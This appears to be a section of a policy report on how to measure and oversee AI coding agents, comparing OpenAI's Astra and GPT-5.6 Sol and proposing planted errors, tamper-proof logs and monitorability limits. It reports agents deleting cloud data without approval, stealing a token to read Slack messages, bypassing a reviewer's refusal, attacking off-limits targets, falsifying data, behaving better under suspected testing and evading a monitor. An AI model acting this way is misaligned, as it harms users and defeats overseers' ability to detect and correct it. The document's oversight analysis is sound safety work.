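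Automated checks can mislead people in the same way. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a project in which an audit stopped running without producing any failure. Another report on the same project calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so a check that had stopped working wasn't counted.

The same problem affects one of OpenAI's main pieces of evidence that Astra behaves better. The company took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to agents, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo it with simulated tools. A monitor then checked for misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI says the monitor judged this from the chain of thought. It raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. A serious flag means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting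 cloud data without approval.

OpenAI reports this as 53% fewer serious actions, but the number of flags depends on how much the monitor notices as well as on what the agent does. If the monitor raises no false alarms, then

flags = serious incidents × share detected

Astra received about 47% as many flags as Sol (34/73). If the monitor was also only 47% as likely to catch serious misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol, the two agents could have misbehaved equally often.

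| Detection rate for Astra, relative to Sol | Astra's serious misbehaviour, relative to Sol |
|---|---|
| 100% | 53% lower |
| 75% | 38% lower |
| 47% | The same |
| 30% | 55% higher |

OpenAI gives no detection rates for this simulation, but it found that Astra's reasoning was generally less informative than Sol's, so the first row is probably too favourable. If the flags are independent, the 95% range is roughly 30% to 69% fewer flags, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

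Detection may not have fallen as low as 47%. Minor flags fell by only 30%, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%. If detection had fallen to 47% for minor and serious misbehaviour alike, minor misbehaviour would have had to rise by about half while serious misbehaviour stayed the same. Flags for searching for passwords and other credentials increased, so the monitor could still detect some misbehaviour. Several of Astra's serious flags also involved conspicuous actions, such as extracting a secret token from a running service and using it to read Slack messages.

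Results based on what an agent did are more convincing, because its actions are visible even when its reasoning is brief. In the workplace tests, Astra caused far fewer misaligned outcomes than Sol. OpenAI also tested how the agents responded after an automatic reviewer refused a command. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI built this test after Astra's training had finished, so Astra could not have trained on it.

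In another test, the agents faced extremely hard hacking challenges with a tempting but off-limits target nearby. Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Apollo Research separately found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol.

So Astra probably does misbehave less than Sol, although the 53% figure is a poor measure of how much less. Tests based on actions can mislead too, because an agent may behave better when it suspects a test. In the coding simulation, that possibility appeared in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of runs and in Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded tasks on which it appeared in either model's reasoning, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. But this check also relies on the reasoning, so it can't rule out suspicion that Astra didn't write down.

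### Conditions that would help preserve the gain

Whether reliability work reduces undetected harm depends partly on the rules companies adopt as their agents improve. Rabanser and colleagues want the required level of reliability to rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful if a person approves its work, but not if it acts alone. They suggest that organisations set minimum consistency and safety scores for moving an agent from a trial to live use.

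Their argument rests on practice in other industries. American aviation, for example, aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Nobody appears to have tested whether such thresholds prevent harm from AI agents, and a strict one is hard to verify. Lijo calculates that an organisation would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. Halving the limit roughly doubles the number of drafts, so a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000. An agent could also meet the threshold while pursuing the wrong goal.

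The best evidence is for planting errors, and most of it comes from airports. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, many airports project images of guns, knives or bombs onto X-rays of real luggage, so that screeners see threats more often and learn whether they caught them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must attend extra training. Its own experiments found that scattering planted targets among ordinary searches helped.

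*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes something similar for people who oversee agents, where those who miss errors would take a break, change tasks or be retrained. It also warns that employers could misuse the results for workplace surveillance. *Human review*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information to test whether human reviewers contribute meaningfully. Employers could also pay reviewers for each planted error they find.

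Planted errors can test automated checks as well. The developer in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* didn't trust a test just because it passed, so she had failures recreated on purpose to confirm that the tests caught them. For agents, evidence is still missing on whether people who practise on planted errors then catch more real ones. Planted errors also measure the catch rate only for the kinds of error somebody thought to plant, which may not include an agent pursuing the wrong goal.

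Gan and Gan propose a minimum for what staff can catch without the automated checker. In their model, keeping staff able to catch at least half of errors during any outage adds about 15% to costs with the best checker and nothing with the weaker ones. Some regulators already require regular practice. To keep an active licence, an American nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Gan and Gan cite studies in which pilots with more recent practice did better at manual flying, but these studies don't prove the practice was the cause.

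Logs that the agent cannot alter address a different weakness. Besides the American agencies' advice on monitored gateways and the EU's logging duty, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes that auditors compare an agent's account of its work with the raw log. In his tests, Qu recorded tool calls through two separate channels, one of which intercepted the agent's commands directly.

There seems to be no study of whether organisations with protected logs have fewer undetected failures. The case for protected logs rests on incidents such as those at OpenAI and Anthropic, where records let investigators reconstruct what happened.

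The last proposal is to set a minimum level of monitorability. OpenAI has promised a conditional version of such a limit but hasn't specified it. It would accept forms of monitoring that don't use written reasoning. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI that improves itself, wants AI companies to agree on limits so that competition doesn't drive monitorability down, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

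No company has shown that such a limit works. Experiments in which extra training restored lost monitorability suggest that companies could meet one, at least with smaller models. Enforcing it may be harder, because a model can influence the measurement. When OpenAI told Astra to be less monitorable on impossible coding tasks, the monitor caught less of its cheating than when OpenAI told it to be more monitorable. A company would therefore need to base the limit partly on tests that don't depend on the model's cooperation.
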